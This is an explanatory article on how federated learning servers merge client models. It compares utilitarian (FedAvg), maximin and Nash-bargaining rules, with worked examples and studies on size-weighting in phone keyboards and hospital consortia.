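# Federated averaging with conflicting clients: utilitarian, egalitarian and bargaining rules for merging models

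## Clients, local objectives and ways of adding up their interests

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed copy to a central server, which combines the copies into a single shared model. McMahan and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Google and Apple have since used the method for their phone keyboards.

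When clients need different things from the model, the procedure that combines their updates (the aggregation rule) determines how well the model serves each client. A client is a technical participant, whereas principals are the people or bodies whose interests the model should serve. A client can represent one principal or many. For example, a phone usually has one owner, while a hospital has thousands of patients.

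### How a training round works

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, describes a typical training round in five steps. The server first picks some of the eligible clients. A phone, for example, might only check in with the server while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients then download a training program and the current model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Each client runs the program on its own data, usually as a series of small steps that each adjust the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. The server then collects the updates and combines them into an aggregate, perhaps dropping the slowest devices. Finally, it applies the aggregate to the shared model. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the best-known algorithm of this kind, averages the clients'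 models in the aggregation step.

In the "cross-device" setting, where the clients are phones, Avent and colleagues give a total population of one million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, and any one phone will probably take part only once. In the "cross-silo" setting, where the clients are organisations in a consortium, there are about 2 to 100 clients, and each can join every round.

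In both settings the server sees updates but never the raw data, so it cannot check directly whether two clients sent back different models because their samples happened to differ or because their users want different things.

### Noisy samples and different goals

Each client's data defines a local objective, a loss function that assigns a number to every possible model, with lower numbers being better for that client. Client i's objective, fᵢ(θ), is the average error that a model with weights θ makes on data of the kind client i holds.

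A small example in Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, separates the two reasons for disagreement. There are N clients, and each wants to estimate a number of its own, μᵢ. Each sees one noisy measurement of that number, with variance σ². The server averages the measurements and sends everyone the result. If μ is the average of all the true numbers, client 1 ends up with an expected squared error of

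(μ − μ₁)² + σ²/N.

Working alone, it would have an error of σ².

If all the clients are trying to estimate the same number, the left-hand term is zero, and a hundred clients who pool their measurements each get a hundredth of the error they would have alone. If the true numbers differ, the left-hand term stays the same size however many measurements each client takes, because it comes from the difference in the clients' goals.

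If σ² is 1 and N is 100, a client whose true number is 0.5 away from the average gets an error of 0.26 from pooling and 1 from working alone, so it should join. A client 1.5 away gets an error of 2.26 from pooling and should stay out. If every client has a hundred measurements instead of one, the first client's error is 0.01 alone but still about 0.25 with pooling. Clients with the same goals can therefore benefit from pooling when data is scarce but not when it is plentiful.

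*Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (2021) describes this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. A model trained only on one client's data has no bias but high variance, while a model trained on everyone's data has low variance but is biased. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) describes a similar pattern during training. When clients differ moderately, all of them collaborate at first, while precision is low. Later, only similar clients collaborate, and finally each client fine-tunes its own model.

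Both forces can affect the same client. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026), a client blends its own model with a model representing the other clients, in proportions r and 1 − r, and uses the blends to judge how much weight it would like to have. Clients reached their best accuracy with r strictly between 0 and 1. This is good evidence that pooling helps but weaker evidence of conflict, since clients with identical goals would also want some weight on their own data, roughly in line with their share of the total. A best r well above that share would suggest different goals. Chakarov and colleagues derive this pattern for the estimation example, where each client's ideal estimate puts more weight on its own measurements than on any other client's if the true numbers differ and all clients have equally good data.

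Clients' data can differ without putting the clients in conflict. Avent and colleagues classify the ways it can differ, and several are fairly harmless in principle. For example, people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths, but they share the rule that links a shape to a letter, so one model may be appropriate. Even then, a model too small to learn the rule for every handwriting style will make errors, and clients could compete over which styles it gets wrong. The harder case is when the same input has different correct answers for different clients. Avent and colleagues give sentiment labels and next-word prediction as examples, because both depend on personal preference and region.

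According to the same survey, most work on artificially divided datasets as of 2019 split an ordinary dataset by label, so that one client might hold mostly pictures of cats and another mostly pictures of dogs. Such a split is a limited test of what happens when goals conflict, because every client would still agree about which pictures show cats, and a sufficiently accurate model would satisfy all of them.

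Some theoretical models exclude this conflict by assumption. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, give client i a payoff of 1 − (Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + 1)^(−β), where sⱼ is the amount of data client j contributes, wᵢⱼ is how useful that data is to client i, and β sets how fast the returns diminish. In their main analysis no wᵢⱼ is negative, so another client's data can be useless to client i but never harmful. They treat harmful data as a separate case.

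Giving each client its own model would avoid much of the problem, but Avent and colleagues list reasons to keep a single model: it can serve clients that have no data, and people can check it by hand before release. Local objectives conflict when they have different best models, so that past some point one client gains only if another loses. When clients with conflicting objectives share a single model, at least one of them has to accept a model that isn't the best for it.

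### Pareto optimality and three welfare rules

*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) treats the task as multi-objective optimisation, where the goal is to find a model that makes every loss f₁, …, fₙ small. Usually no model minimises all of them at once. A weaker requirement is Pareto optimality, which a model meets when no other model is better for one client and at least as good for all the others. A model that fails this test is hard to defend, since at least one client could do better without making any other client worse off. But many models can pass the test, and it doesn't rank them.

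Ranking the candidate merged models requires a welfare rule. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) argued in *Agnostic Federated Learning* that the field had not carefully examined which loss it was trying to minimise, and choosing a welfare rule is one way to address that question. We define client i's utility as minus its loss, uᵢ = −fᵢ, so that higher is better.

The utilitarian rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities:

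maximise Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ, which is the same as minimising Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ,

where the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. Small gains for many clients can outweigh a large loss for one. The usual weight is the client's share of all the training examples, although Avent and colleagues say that once objectives differ it is no longer clear that all examples should count equally. The utilitarian rule is sometimes built into the vocabulary. Alkarmi and colleagues define total welfare as the sum of the clients' payoffs minus their costs, and "socially optimal" in their paper means whatever maximises that sum.

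The egalitarian rule, or maximin rule, looks only at the client that does worst:

maximise minᵢ uᵢ, which is the same as minimising maxᵢ fᵢ.

In economics and political philosophy, maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*). People often trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, but his principle concerns primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than utilities, so a rule about model losses shares little with it beyond its form. Experiments usually use a softer version of the rule. *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025), for example, uses mean accuracy across clients as the utilitarian measure and accuracy among the worst 10 per cent as the egalitarian one.

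The third rule comes from bargaining theory. It maximises the Nash product, which multiplies together the clients' gains over a fallback point:

maximise Πᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ), over models for which every uᵢ is greater than dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the utility client i would have without an agreement. An obvious candidate is the utility from training alone on one's own data, which Alkarmi and colleagues call the natural outside option. Some fallback is necessary because a loss is normally zero or more, so minus the loss is zero or less, and a product of such numbers would be a useless guide. Zhang and colleagues write the rule as a weighted sum of logarithms of utilities and require the utilities to be positive. With equal weights and gains in place of utilities, this is the same rule as the product. The logarithm falls without limit as a client's gain approaches zero, so the rule avoids leaving anyone with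 almost no gain. An extra unit of gain also counts for less the more a client already has.

The rules respond differently when one client's loss is rescaled. Doubling a client's loss function, which amounts to changing its units, doubles the client's weight in a weighted sum and may make it the worst-off client under maximin. The Nash choice does not change, provided the fallback is rescaled too, because every product doubles. Some clients also have noisy data and would have a high loss under any model. One remedy is to use the loss gap, which is a client's loss under the shared model minus the lowest loss it could reach with a model of its own. Maximin on losses and maximin on loss gaps can favour different clients.

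A weighted sum with positive weights always picks a Pareto optimal model, and so does the Nash product. Maximin can pick a model that is not Pareto optimal. If one model gives two clients losses of 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.1, the largest loss is the same, so maximin needs a tie-break to prefer the second.

Maximin also differs from parity, which means equal results for all clients. Suppose one model gives each of two clients a loss of 0.5, and another gives them losses of 0.4 and 0.1. Parity favours the first model because its losses are equal, while maximin favours the second because its worst-off client has a loss of 0.4 rather than 0.5. Both clients are better off with the second model. A server could improve its parity score by making the model worse for the clients it serves well. Improving results for the worst-off client will often narrow the spread too, so the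 two can look alike in practice, but Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, list them as separate notions of fairness. One is uniform performance across clients, and the other is a smaller maximum loss among protected groups, for which Mohri and colleagues coined the name "good-intent fairness".

### Two clients and one probability

A small example from a proof by Mohri and colleagues makes the rules easier to compare and can be worked by hand. There is a single input, and its label is either 0 or 1. The model outputs one number, the probability p that the label is 1. Client A's labels are always 1, while client B's are 1 half the time. For example, p could determine how strongly a keyboard suggests a certain emoji, which A's users always accept and B's users accept half the time.

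The loss is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that actually occurred. Averaged over each client's labels, this gives

f_A = −ln p

f_B = −0.5 ln p − 0.5 ln(1 − p).

A's loss is lowest at p = 1, where it is zero. B's labels are a coin flip, so its loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is ln 2, or about 0.693. Both label distributions are known exactly, so there is no sampling noise and collecting more data would change nothing.

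| p | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.780 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.780 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 2.308 |

No p below 0.5 is Pareto optimal, because raising p in that range lowers both clients' losses. The slope of A's loss is −1/p, which is always negative. The slope of B's loss is (2p − 1) / (2p(1 − p)), which is negative below 0.5 and positive above it. For example, moving from p = 0.3 to p = 0.7 cuts A's loss by more than two thirds and leaves B's unchanged.

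The clients' interests conflict when p is between 0.5 and 1. Raising p in this range lowers A's loss and raises B's, and lowering it does the opposite. Below 0.5, which is B's best point, lowering p further raises both losses. So no change from a p between 0.5 and 1 can help one client without hurting the other, and every value in this range is Pareto optimal. This includes p = 1, where B's loss is infinite, because any other value would be worse for A.

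Choosing among them requires a welfare judgement. The weighted sum needs a weight for each client, and maximin requires deciding whether to compare losses or loss gaps. The Nash product needs a fallback point. Training alone cannot be the fallback here, because A would reach a loss of 0 and B a loss of 0.693, and no shared p gives either client a lower loss. The fallback has to be worse for both clients than training alone, such as an older model they would otherwise have to keep using.

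## FedAvg: minimising a data-weighted sum of losses

The model that minimises a weighted sum of client losses depends on the weights. FedAvg weights each client in proportion to its number of training examples.

### The algorithm

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* describes FedAvg with three settings: C, the fraction of clients taking part in each round; E, the number of passes each client makes over its own data; and B, the batch size. The server starts with a model θ, and each round then goes as follows.

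1. The server picks a random fraction C of the clients and sends them θ.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into batches of B examples. For each batch it takes one step of gradient descent, which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most reduces the loss on that batch. It goes through all its data E times.
3. Client i sends back its changed model, θᵢ.
4. The server replaces θ with the weighted average Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)θᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of examples client i holds and n is the total for the clients taking part.

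Whether averaging the weights of neural networks produces a good model can depend on whether the networks started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either of them when they had started from the same weights. In FedAvg, all the clients in a round start from the same θ.

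### The original experiments

McMahan and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce communication, since phones have slow uploads. They compared how many rounds FedAvg and a baseline, FedSGD, needed to reach a target accuracy. In FedSGD, each chosen client computes a single gradient on all its data.

The hardest test in the FedAvg paper used MNIST images of handwritten digits, sorted by label and cut into 200 blocks of 300. Each of 100 clients received two blocks, so most had only two digits. FedSGD reached 99 per cent accuracy in 483 rounds. FedAvg needed 173 rounds with its best settings, compared with 18 when the images were shuffled among the clients. With five passes over the local data per round and each client's data in a single batch, FedAvg took 1,000 rounds, more than twice as many as FedSGD.

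FedAvg reduced the number of rounds by more when the data was split more naturally among clients. In one split, each of 1,146 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays was a client, and the model predicted the next character of text. The number of rounds fell from 3,906 to 41. In another, the clients were more than 500,000 people who posted on a social network, each limited to 5,000 words, and the number of rounds fell from 820 to 35.

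These results are good evidence that FedAvg can train a shared model on uneven data with little communication, but much weaker evidence about how it treats clients whose objectives conflict. Every MNIST client had 600 images, so weighting by size was the same as weighting equally, and the data were split by label, which creates little conflict. The targets were accuracies over a whole test set, so the model could do badly on a Shakespearean role with very few lines without changing the result much.

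### Why one local step equals training on pooled data

Suppose one computer held all n examples. It would minimise the average loss over them, f(θ). Grouping the examples by client gives

f(θ) = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) fᵢ(θ),

where fᵢ is client i's average loss on its own examples. The weights nᵢ/n appear because a client with more examples contributes more terms to the average.

Now suppose that every client takes part and takes one gradient step on all its data. With step size η, client i sends back θ − η∇fᵢ(θ), where ∇fᵢ is the gradient of its loss. The server's average is

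Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)(θ − η∇fᵢ(θ)) = θ − η Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)∇fᵢ(θ) = θ − η∇f(θ).

The first equality holds because the weights add up to 1. The result is the step the single computer would have taken, so repeating it produces the same sequence of models as training on the pooled data.

In this case the final model doesn't depend on which client holds which example. It would be the same if two hospitals merged, or if one gave half its records to another. The equality no longer holds when clients take several steps between averagings, because after the first step each client computes its gradients at its own model.

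### The utilitarian reading

Zhang and colleagues call the objective Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)fᵢ utilitarian, defining each client's utility as its negative loss. They describe nᵢ/n as only the usual choice of weights, so FedAvg combines a utilitarian rule with a separate decision about how much each client counts.

This reading assumes that losses are comparable between clients, so that a fall of 0.1 in one client's loss makes up for a rise of 0.1 in the loss of an equally weighted client. A common loss function measures every client's prediction error in the same unit, but the same error can matter more to some clients than to others. For example, a false seizure alarm is a minor problem on a ward with a nurse nearby, but a bigger one for someone who lives alone and calls an ambulance.

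It also assumes that the loss measures what clients care about. Zhang and colleagues write that utility would ideally be test accuracy, and that training loss is a substitute because accuracy is hard to optimise directly. Loss can rise without accuracy falling, for example when a model becomes less confident in its correct answers.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how a society should rank lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the premises of his aggregation theorem (Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*):

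- Each individual's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory, so we can give every outcome a number such that the individual ranks lotteries by their average number.
- The overall ranking follows expected utility theory too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall.

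It follows that the overall ranking is a ranking by a sum of individual utilities, given a suitable choice of scale for each person.

A small example shows why the premises exclude maximin. Suppose one model gives two clients utilities of 1 and 0, a second gives them 0 and 1, and a third gives them 0.4 each. A society that values each model by its worst-off client gives the first two models a value of 0 and the third 0.4, so it prefers the third model to a coin flip between the first two. But the coin flip gives each client an expected utility of 0.5, so both clients prefer it, and society's preference violates the third premise. Some people would give up the premise rather than maximin. The coin flip always leaves one client with a utility of 0, and Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the premise.

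In federated learning the outcomes are models, and a lottery could be a training run whose result depends on chance. A client's utility in Harsanyi's sense is minus its loss only if the client is indifferent between a certain loss of 0.5 and an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8. A hospital that can only use a model with a loss below 0.6 would prefer the certain 0.5, so its utility is not minus its loss. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected more broadly that utilities derived from choices under risk may not measure well-being at all. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one.

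Even if we accept its premises, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each client should get. Multiplying a person's utilities by 2 leaves that person's ranking of lotteries unchanged. But u_A + u_B equals ½(2u_A) + u_B, so A's weight is 1 if we measure A's utility by u_A and ½ if we measure it by 2u_A. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* states the standard criticism that the theorem cannot separate a person's weight from that person's utility scale. FedAvg uses the loss function for the scale and the example counts for the weights, and neither choice comes from the theorem.

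Harsanyi's other main argument suggests a way to choose the weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society, which leads to equal weights for all members. To apply this to federated learning, we have to decide who the members are. If each client counts as a member, all clients get equal weight, but if each training example does, client i gets weight nᵢ/n. When the clients are hospitals, we might prefer to count each patient as a member.

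### What the weights do to two clients

The two-client emoji example shows how much depends on this. Client A's labels are always 1, client B's are 1 half the time, and the model outputs one probability p. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum is

w f_A + (1 − w) f_B = −((1 + w)/2) ln p − ((1 − w)/2) ln(1 − p).

This is the cross-entropy for data in which a fraction (1 + w)/2 of the labels are 1, so the minimum is at p = (1 + w)/2.

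| A's share of the examples | p | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.698 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 0.995 | 0.005 | 2.65 |

As w goes from 0 to 1, p covers the whole Pareto optimal range, from 0.5 to 1, so the weights alone determine which Pareto optimal model FedAvg selects.

A server's choice of metric can hide this. With a 90:10 split, moving from p = 0.75 to p = 0.95 cuts the average loss per example from 0.343 to 0.199 but raises the average loss per client from 0.562 to 0.787.

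How much this matters to B's users depends on how the keyboard uses p. If it shows the emoji whenever p is above 0.5, they see the same suggestions at 0.75 as at 0.95. If p determines how prominently the emoji appears, they will notice the difference.

### Size as precision and size as voting power

Giving larger clients more weight makes statistical sense when clients' data come from similar distributions, because a larger dataset then typically produces a more reliable local model. *FedVG* (2026) gives this as the usual justification but notes that it may fail when the distributions differ.

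A version of the estimation problem from the previous section shows both cases. A has 90 noisy measurements and B has 10, each with variance 1. If both clients want the same number, size weights average all 100 measurements, and the expected squared error is 0.01. Giving the two clients' averages equal weight raises it to 0.028. B should accept A having nine times its weight, because B's own estimate gets better.

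Now suppose that the numbers they want differ by d. If we decide to count the two clients equally and minimise the average of their expected squared errors, the best weight on A's data is

a = (d²/2 + 1/n_B) / (d² + 1/n_A + 1/n_B).

When d is 0, this is n_A/(n_A + n_B), or 0.9, which is the FedAvg weight. When d is 0.5, it falls to 0.62. If both clients then collect a hundred times as much data, it falls to 0.50, because each client's average is already precise and A's extra measurements add almost nothing. FedAvg would still give A a weight of 0.9, so A's larger dataset would only give it more influence over the result.

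Size weights can still be reasonable when clients' goals differ, if the number of examples tracks future use. A person who types ten times as much sees ten times as many keyboard suggestions, so minimising the loss per example is a way of minimising total errors across everything people type.

In other settings, the number of examples depends partly on how the data were prepared. Baykara, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets*, treated each of four public collections of brain recordings as a hospital. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and let the windows overlap, by up to 95 per cent in one collection, to balance the classes. The Helsinki collection had 79 of the 129 patients and most of the recorded seizures, but ended up with under 6 per cent of the examples. The CHB-MIT collection, with 22 patients,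 had 77 per cent. Weighting by examples therefore gave the smallest weight to Helsinki, the collection with the most patients.

Equal weights have a similar problem because they depend on what counts as a client. A hospital group that registers its three sites separately would triple its weight, whereas under size weights its total weight would stay the same.

### Comparisons of size weights and equal weights

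*Are All Users Treated Fairly in Federated Learning Systems?* (Michieli and Ozay, 2021) compared FedAvg with FairAvg, a version that gives every participating client the same weight. The comparison used five datasets with between 30 and 1,000 clients and very uneven client sizes. In the synthetic dataset, for instance, clients had 320 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 1,052. In each round, 2, 5 or 10 clients took part, and each made 20 passes over its data. The table gives the shared model's accuracy in the final round, first with size weights and then with equal weights.

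| Dataset | 2 clients | 5 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 75.9 / 76.4 | 70.4 / 78.7 | 70.6 / 78.9 |
| MNIST (digits) | 85.1 / 86.5 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 92.6 / 92.8 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 66.2 / 70.9 | 77.0 / 77.6 | 82.3 / 81.5 |
| Sent140 (sentiment) | 63.3 / 63.6 | 67.2 / 67.5 | 69.5 / 69.3 |
| Shakespeare | 36.1 / 36.1 | 41.1 / 40.5 | 42.4 / 42.1 |

Equal weights did better in 10 of the 15 comparisons and size weights in 4. Most of the differences were under 1.5 points, though, and with ten clients per round size weights did better on three of the five datasets. Accuracy under FedAvg also varied from round to round, so final-round accuracy alone is a noisy measure. Michieli and Ozay suggest that equal weights help most when each client has only a few of the classes, because a few large clients can otherwise pull the model towards the classes they hold. The synthetic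 and MNIST results fit this explanation. The FEMNIST results fit it less well, since neither rule was clearly better even though each client had at most three classes.

Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, using equal weights as a control in their study of UPGrad, a method for removing conflict between clients' updates. They divided each of two image datasets unevenly among 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, and repeated each comparison with ten random seeds. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday images, the ten clients with the least data held 34 per cent of the weight under FedAvg. Equal weights raised their share to 50 per cent and increased test accuracy by 0.96 points, with a gain on nine of the ten seeds. On a set of pet photographs, accuracy rose by 1.37 points, with a gain on every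 seed. Equal weights matched UPGrad on CIFAR-10 and beat it on the pet photographs.

The gain on the pet photographs is less certain. The training procedure left out about a fifth of them, and UPGrad's gain nearly vanished when Gwardys and colleagues included those photographs. They did not repeat the equal-weights run with the full data. They also found no clear effect of equal weights on the worst-off client's accuracy on either dataset.

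If size stands for precision, these results are surprising, because the clients agreed about what the pictures showed and size weights should have had the advantage. One possible explanation is that FedAvg counts size twice. A client with more data takes more local steps in each round, so it usually sends back a larger change, which the server multiplies by a larger weight. On CIFAR-10 the number of local steps ranged from 7 to 165. This explanation is weaker for the pet photographs, where clients took only one to three steps.

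The seizure study gives clearer support for it. Baykara and colleagues compared size weights and equal weights with a third method, in which every hospital trains on a random subset of 10,000 examples each round and the server averages the results equally. This equalises the number of steps as well as the weights. They also trained a model on the pooled data. The figures are percentage accuracies, and guessing would score about 50.

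| Test data | Share of examples | Size weights | Equal weights | Equal subsets | Trained in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 77% | 89.0 | 82.6 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| Siena | 10% | 58.9 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| NCH | 8% | 50.6 | 55.4 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| Helsinki | 6% | 50.8 | 53.8 | 81.7 | 91.9 |
| All examples together | | 80.8 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| Average of the four hospitals | | 62.3 | 65.1 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

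As in the emoji example, size weights did better than equal weights on all the examples together but worse on the average across hospitals. The size-weighted model was no better than guessing at two of the four hospitals. Equal weights alone helped only a little, probably because CHB-MIT still took over 13 times as many steps per round as Helsinki. The equal subsets helped far more, although part of that gain came from shorter local training. With subsets of 40,000 examples, which were just as equal, the average across hospitals was 72.3 per cent.

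The centrally trained model minimised the average loss over all the examples, so it also gave CHB-MIT 77 per cent of the weight. Yet it reached 91.9 per cent on Helsinki, where size-weighted FedAvg reached 50.8 per cent. Helsinki's poor result under FedAvg therefore came mostly from FedAvg failing to minimise the data-weighted sum, and much less from the sum itself.

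## Data-size weighting in phone keyboards and hospital consortia

In 2018 Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, weighted each phone's update by the amount of data it was trained on, as in FedAvg, so people who typed more had more influence on the shared model. By 2023 it weighted every phone's update equally, because of a change made to protect privacy. In both periods, a phone could influence the model only if it was charging, idle and on wi-fi when the server needed it.

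### Size weights in an early Gboard model

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes a neural network that Google trained with FedAvg to suggest the next word. Each phone's weight therefore depended on how much its owner typed. Over 3,000 rounds, 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences, or about 400 per phone.

On text stored on users' phones, the phone-trained network's top suggestion was right 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent for the same network trained on a server with logged text and 12.5 per cent for Gboard's older model, which relied on counts of short word sequences. These results are good evidence for training on phones, but they don't measure how accurate the suggestions were for light typists. The score was the number of correct predictions divided by the number of words, so heavy typists probably counted for more in the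 test as well as in training.

### How a phone gets to take part

To join the training, a phone had to be idle, charging and on wi-fi, and have at least 2 gigabytes of memory. It also had to be in North America, with the US English model switched on.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how the server selects phones for each round. Tens of thousands of phones may report that they are ready in a given period, and the server typically picks a few hundred. It uses reservoir sampling, which draws a random sample from a stream of arrivals without knowing in advance how many there will be. If too few of the selected phones report back in time, the server abandons the round.

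The sampling is therefore random only among the phones that connect, not among all keyboard users. A phone left on a charger every night has many more chances to be sampled than one charged for half an hour at work.

In *Applied Federated Learning*, Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) trained a model to decide when Gboard should suggest a web search. Each round aimed for 100 phones, and at least 80 per cent of those gathered had to report back within two minutes. Most rounds finished around midnight in North America. The model's loss was higher on phones that trained during the American day. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of these were older phones whose batteries needed charging more often. Many others were in and around India, where it was evening. They took part because their language setting was US English by default, although the model was meant for users in the United States and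 Canada. Until Google fixed this, people outside the intended group had some influence over the model.

### A privacy limit that also limits influence

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, changed FedAvg so that the finished model would reveal very little about any one user. They used differential privacy, which compares training on a dataset d with training on a dataset d′ that differs only by adding or removing all of one user's data. For every set R of possible models, the training procedure M must satisfy

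Pr[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the two runs are almost equally likely to produce any given model, so inspecting the model reveals little about the user. The guarantee covers a user's whole history rather than single examples, because someone may type the same sensitive phrase many times.

The method adds three steps to FedAvg.

1. The server caps each user's weight at wₖ = min(nₖ/ŵ, 1), where nₖ is the number of examples user k has and ŵ is a chosen number of examples. Anyone with more than ŵ examples gets the same weight as someone with exactly ŵ.
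2. Each phone clips its update. If the update Δ is longer than a limit S, the phone shrinks it to length S by multiplying it by S/‖Δ‖. The length ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the model's weights.
3. The server averages the clipped updates and adds random noise in proportion to S.

The noise has to hide the largest contribution any user could make, and no fixed amount of noise can hide an unlimited contribution. So limiting what the model can reveal about one user requires limiting how far that user can move the model, which also limits the user's voting power.

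Google did not adopt it for that reason. McMahan and colleagues say their main goal was to protect individuals' data, and *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) presents the technique as part of a long effort to improve the keyboard's privacy.

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on posts by 763,430 Reddit users. They estimated that accuracy would fall only from 17.62 to 17.49 per cent with an ε of 4.6. However, they had cut the data so that every user had exactly 1,600 tokens (roughly, words) and therefore a weight of 1, so the experiment couldn't show how a cap affects light users.

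*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the version Google deployed. The server adds the clipped updates and divides by a fixed target number of phones, usually 6,500, so every update has the same weight regardless of nₖ, the number of training examples on the phone. The noise added for privacy has a standard deviation seven times the clipping limit. By then, Google had launched more than twenty language models trained this way and required differential privacy for all later ones.

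### One heavy user and one light user

Suppose one user has 2,000 sentences on their phone and another has 100. The heavy user's phone takes more training steps, so its update might have length 10 and the light user's length 2. We can measure each user's influence in a round by multiplying their weight by the length of their update.

| Rule | Weights, heavy to light | Lengths after clipping | Influence, heavy to light |
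|---|---|---|---|
| Size weights | 20 to 1 | 10 and 2 | 100 to 1 |
| Weight capped at 400 sentences | 4 to 1 | 10 and 2 | 20 to 1 |
| Same cap, updates clipped at 5 | 4 to 1 | 5 and 2 | 10 to 1 |
| Equal weights, updates clipped at 5 | 1 to 1 | 5 and 2 | 2.5 to 1 |

Xu and colleagues used the rule in the bottom row. The heavy user still has more influence, because clipping limits long updates without lengthening short ones.

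A phone's influence also builds up over the rounds. If a phone can take part at most P times and the clipping limit is C, the total length of the updates it sends is at most P × C. To keep P low, Google put a timer on each phone that stops it from rejoining too soon. In one training run for US English, the timer was 48 hours and a phone took part up to seven times in 2,800 rounds. In another, the timer was 144 hours and a phone took part at most twice in 1,360 rounds.

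These limits apply to devices rather than people, so someone who types on two phones can have up to twice the influence of someone with one, and a family that shares a tablet shares a single device's influence.

### Clipping and users with unusual needs

A user's update can be large because the user has a lot of data or because the current model works badly for them. In the second case, clipping reduces the influence of the users who most need the model to change.

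The emoji example shows how this could happen. Suppose 90 users are like client A and always accept the emoji, while 10 are like client B and accept it half the time. The model has one adjustable number, z, and suggests the emoji with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each user takes one gradient step, and all the updates have equal weight. An A user pushes z up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and a B user pushes it down by an amount proportional to p − 0.5. Training settles where the pushes balance:

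90(1 − p) = 10(p − 0.5), which gives p = 0.95.

At this point each A user pushes with a force of 0.05 and each B user with a force of 0.45. The B users are outnumbered nine to one, but they push nine times as hard. Now suppose we clip every push at 0.1. The A users are unaffected, but the B users' combined push falls to 1, so the balance becomes

90(1 − p) = 1, which gives p = 0.989.

The B users' loss rises from 1.52 to 2.26, while the A users' loss falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Everyone has the same weight and clipping limit, yet the result is much closer to what the majority wants. Clipping protects users from one person with a very long update, but it can hurt a minority with different needs.

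McMahan and colleagues warn that clipping introduces bias, and write that the limit would ideally exceed the length of nearly all updates. But a higher limit requires more noise. Xu and colleagues estimated the median update length and used it to fix the limit at 5 for a British English model. If the lengths stayed similar, clipping would have shortened about half the updates.

It's hard to know how much this matters in Gboard. A real language model has millions of weights, so it can learn different suggestions for different contexts. The noise and the limited number of rounds also affect the final model. Google trains separate models by language and country, which removes some of the most obvious conflicts. But two British English users can still want different words after the same phrase, and Xu and colleagues report results by language rather than by type of user.

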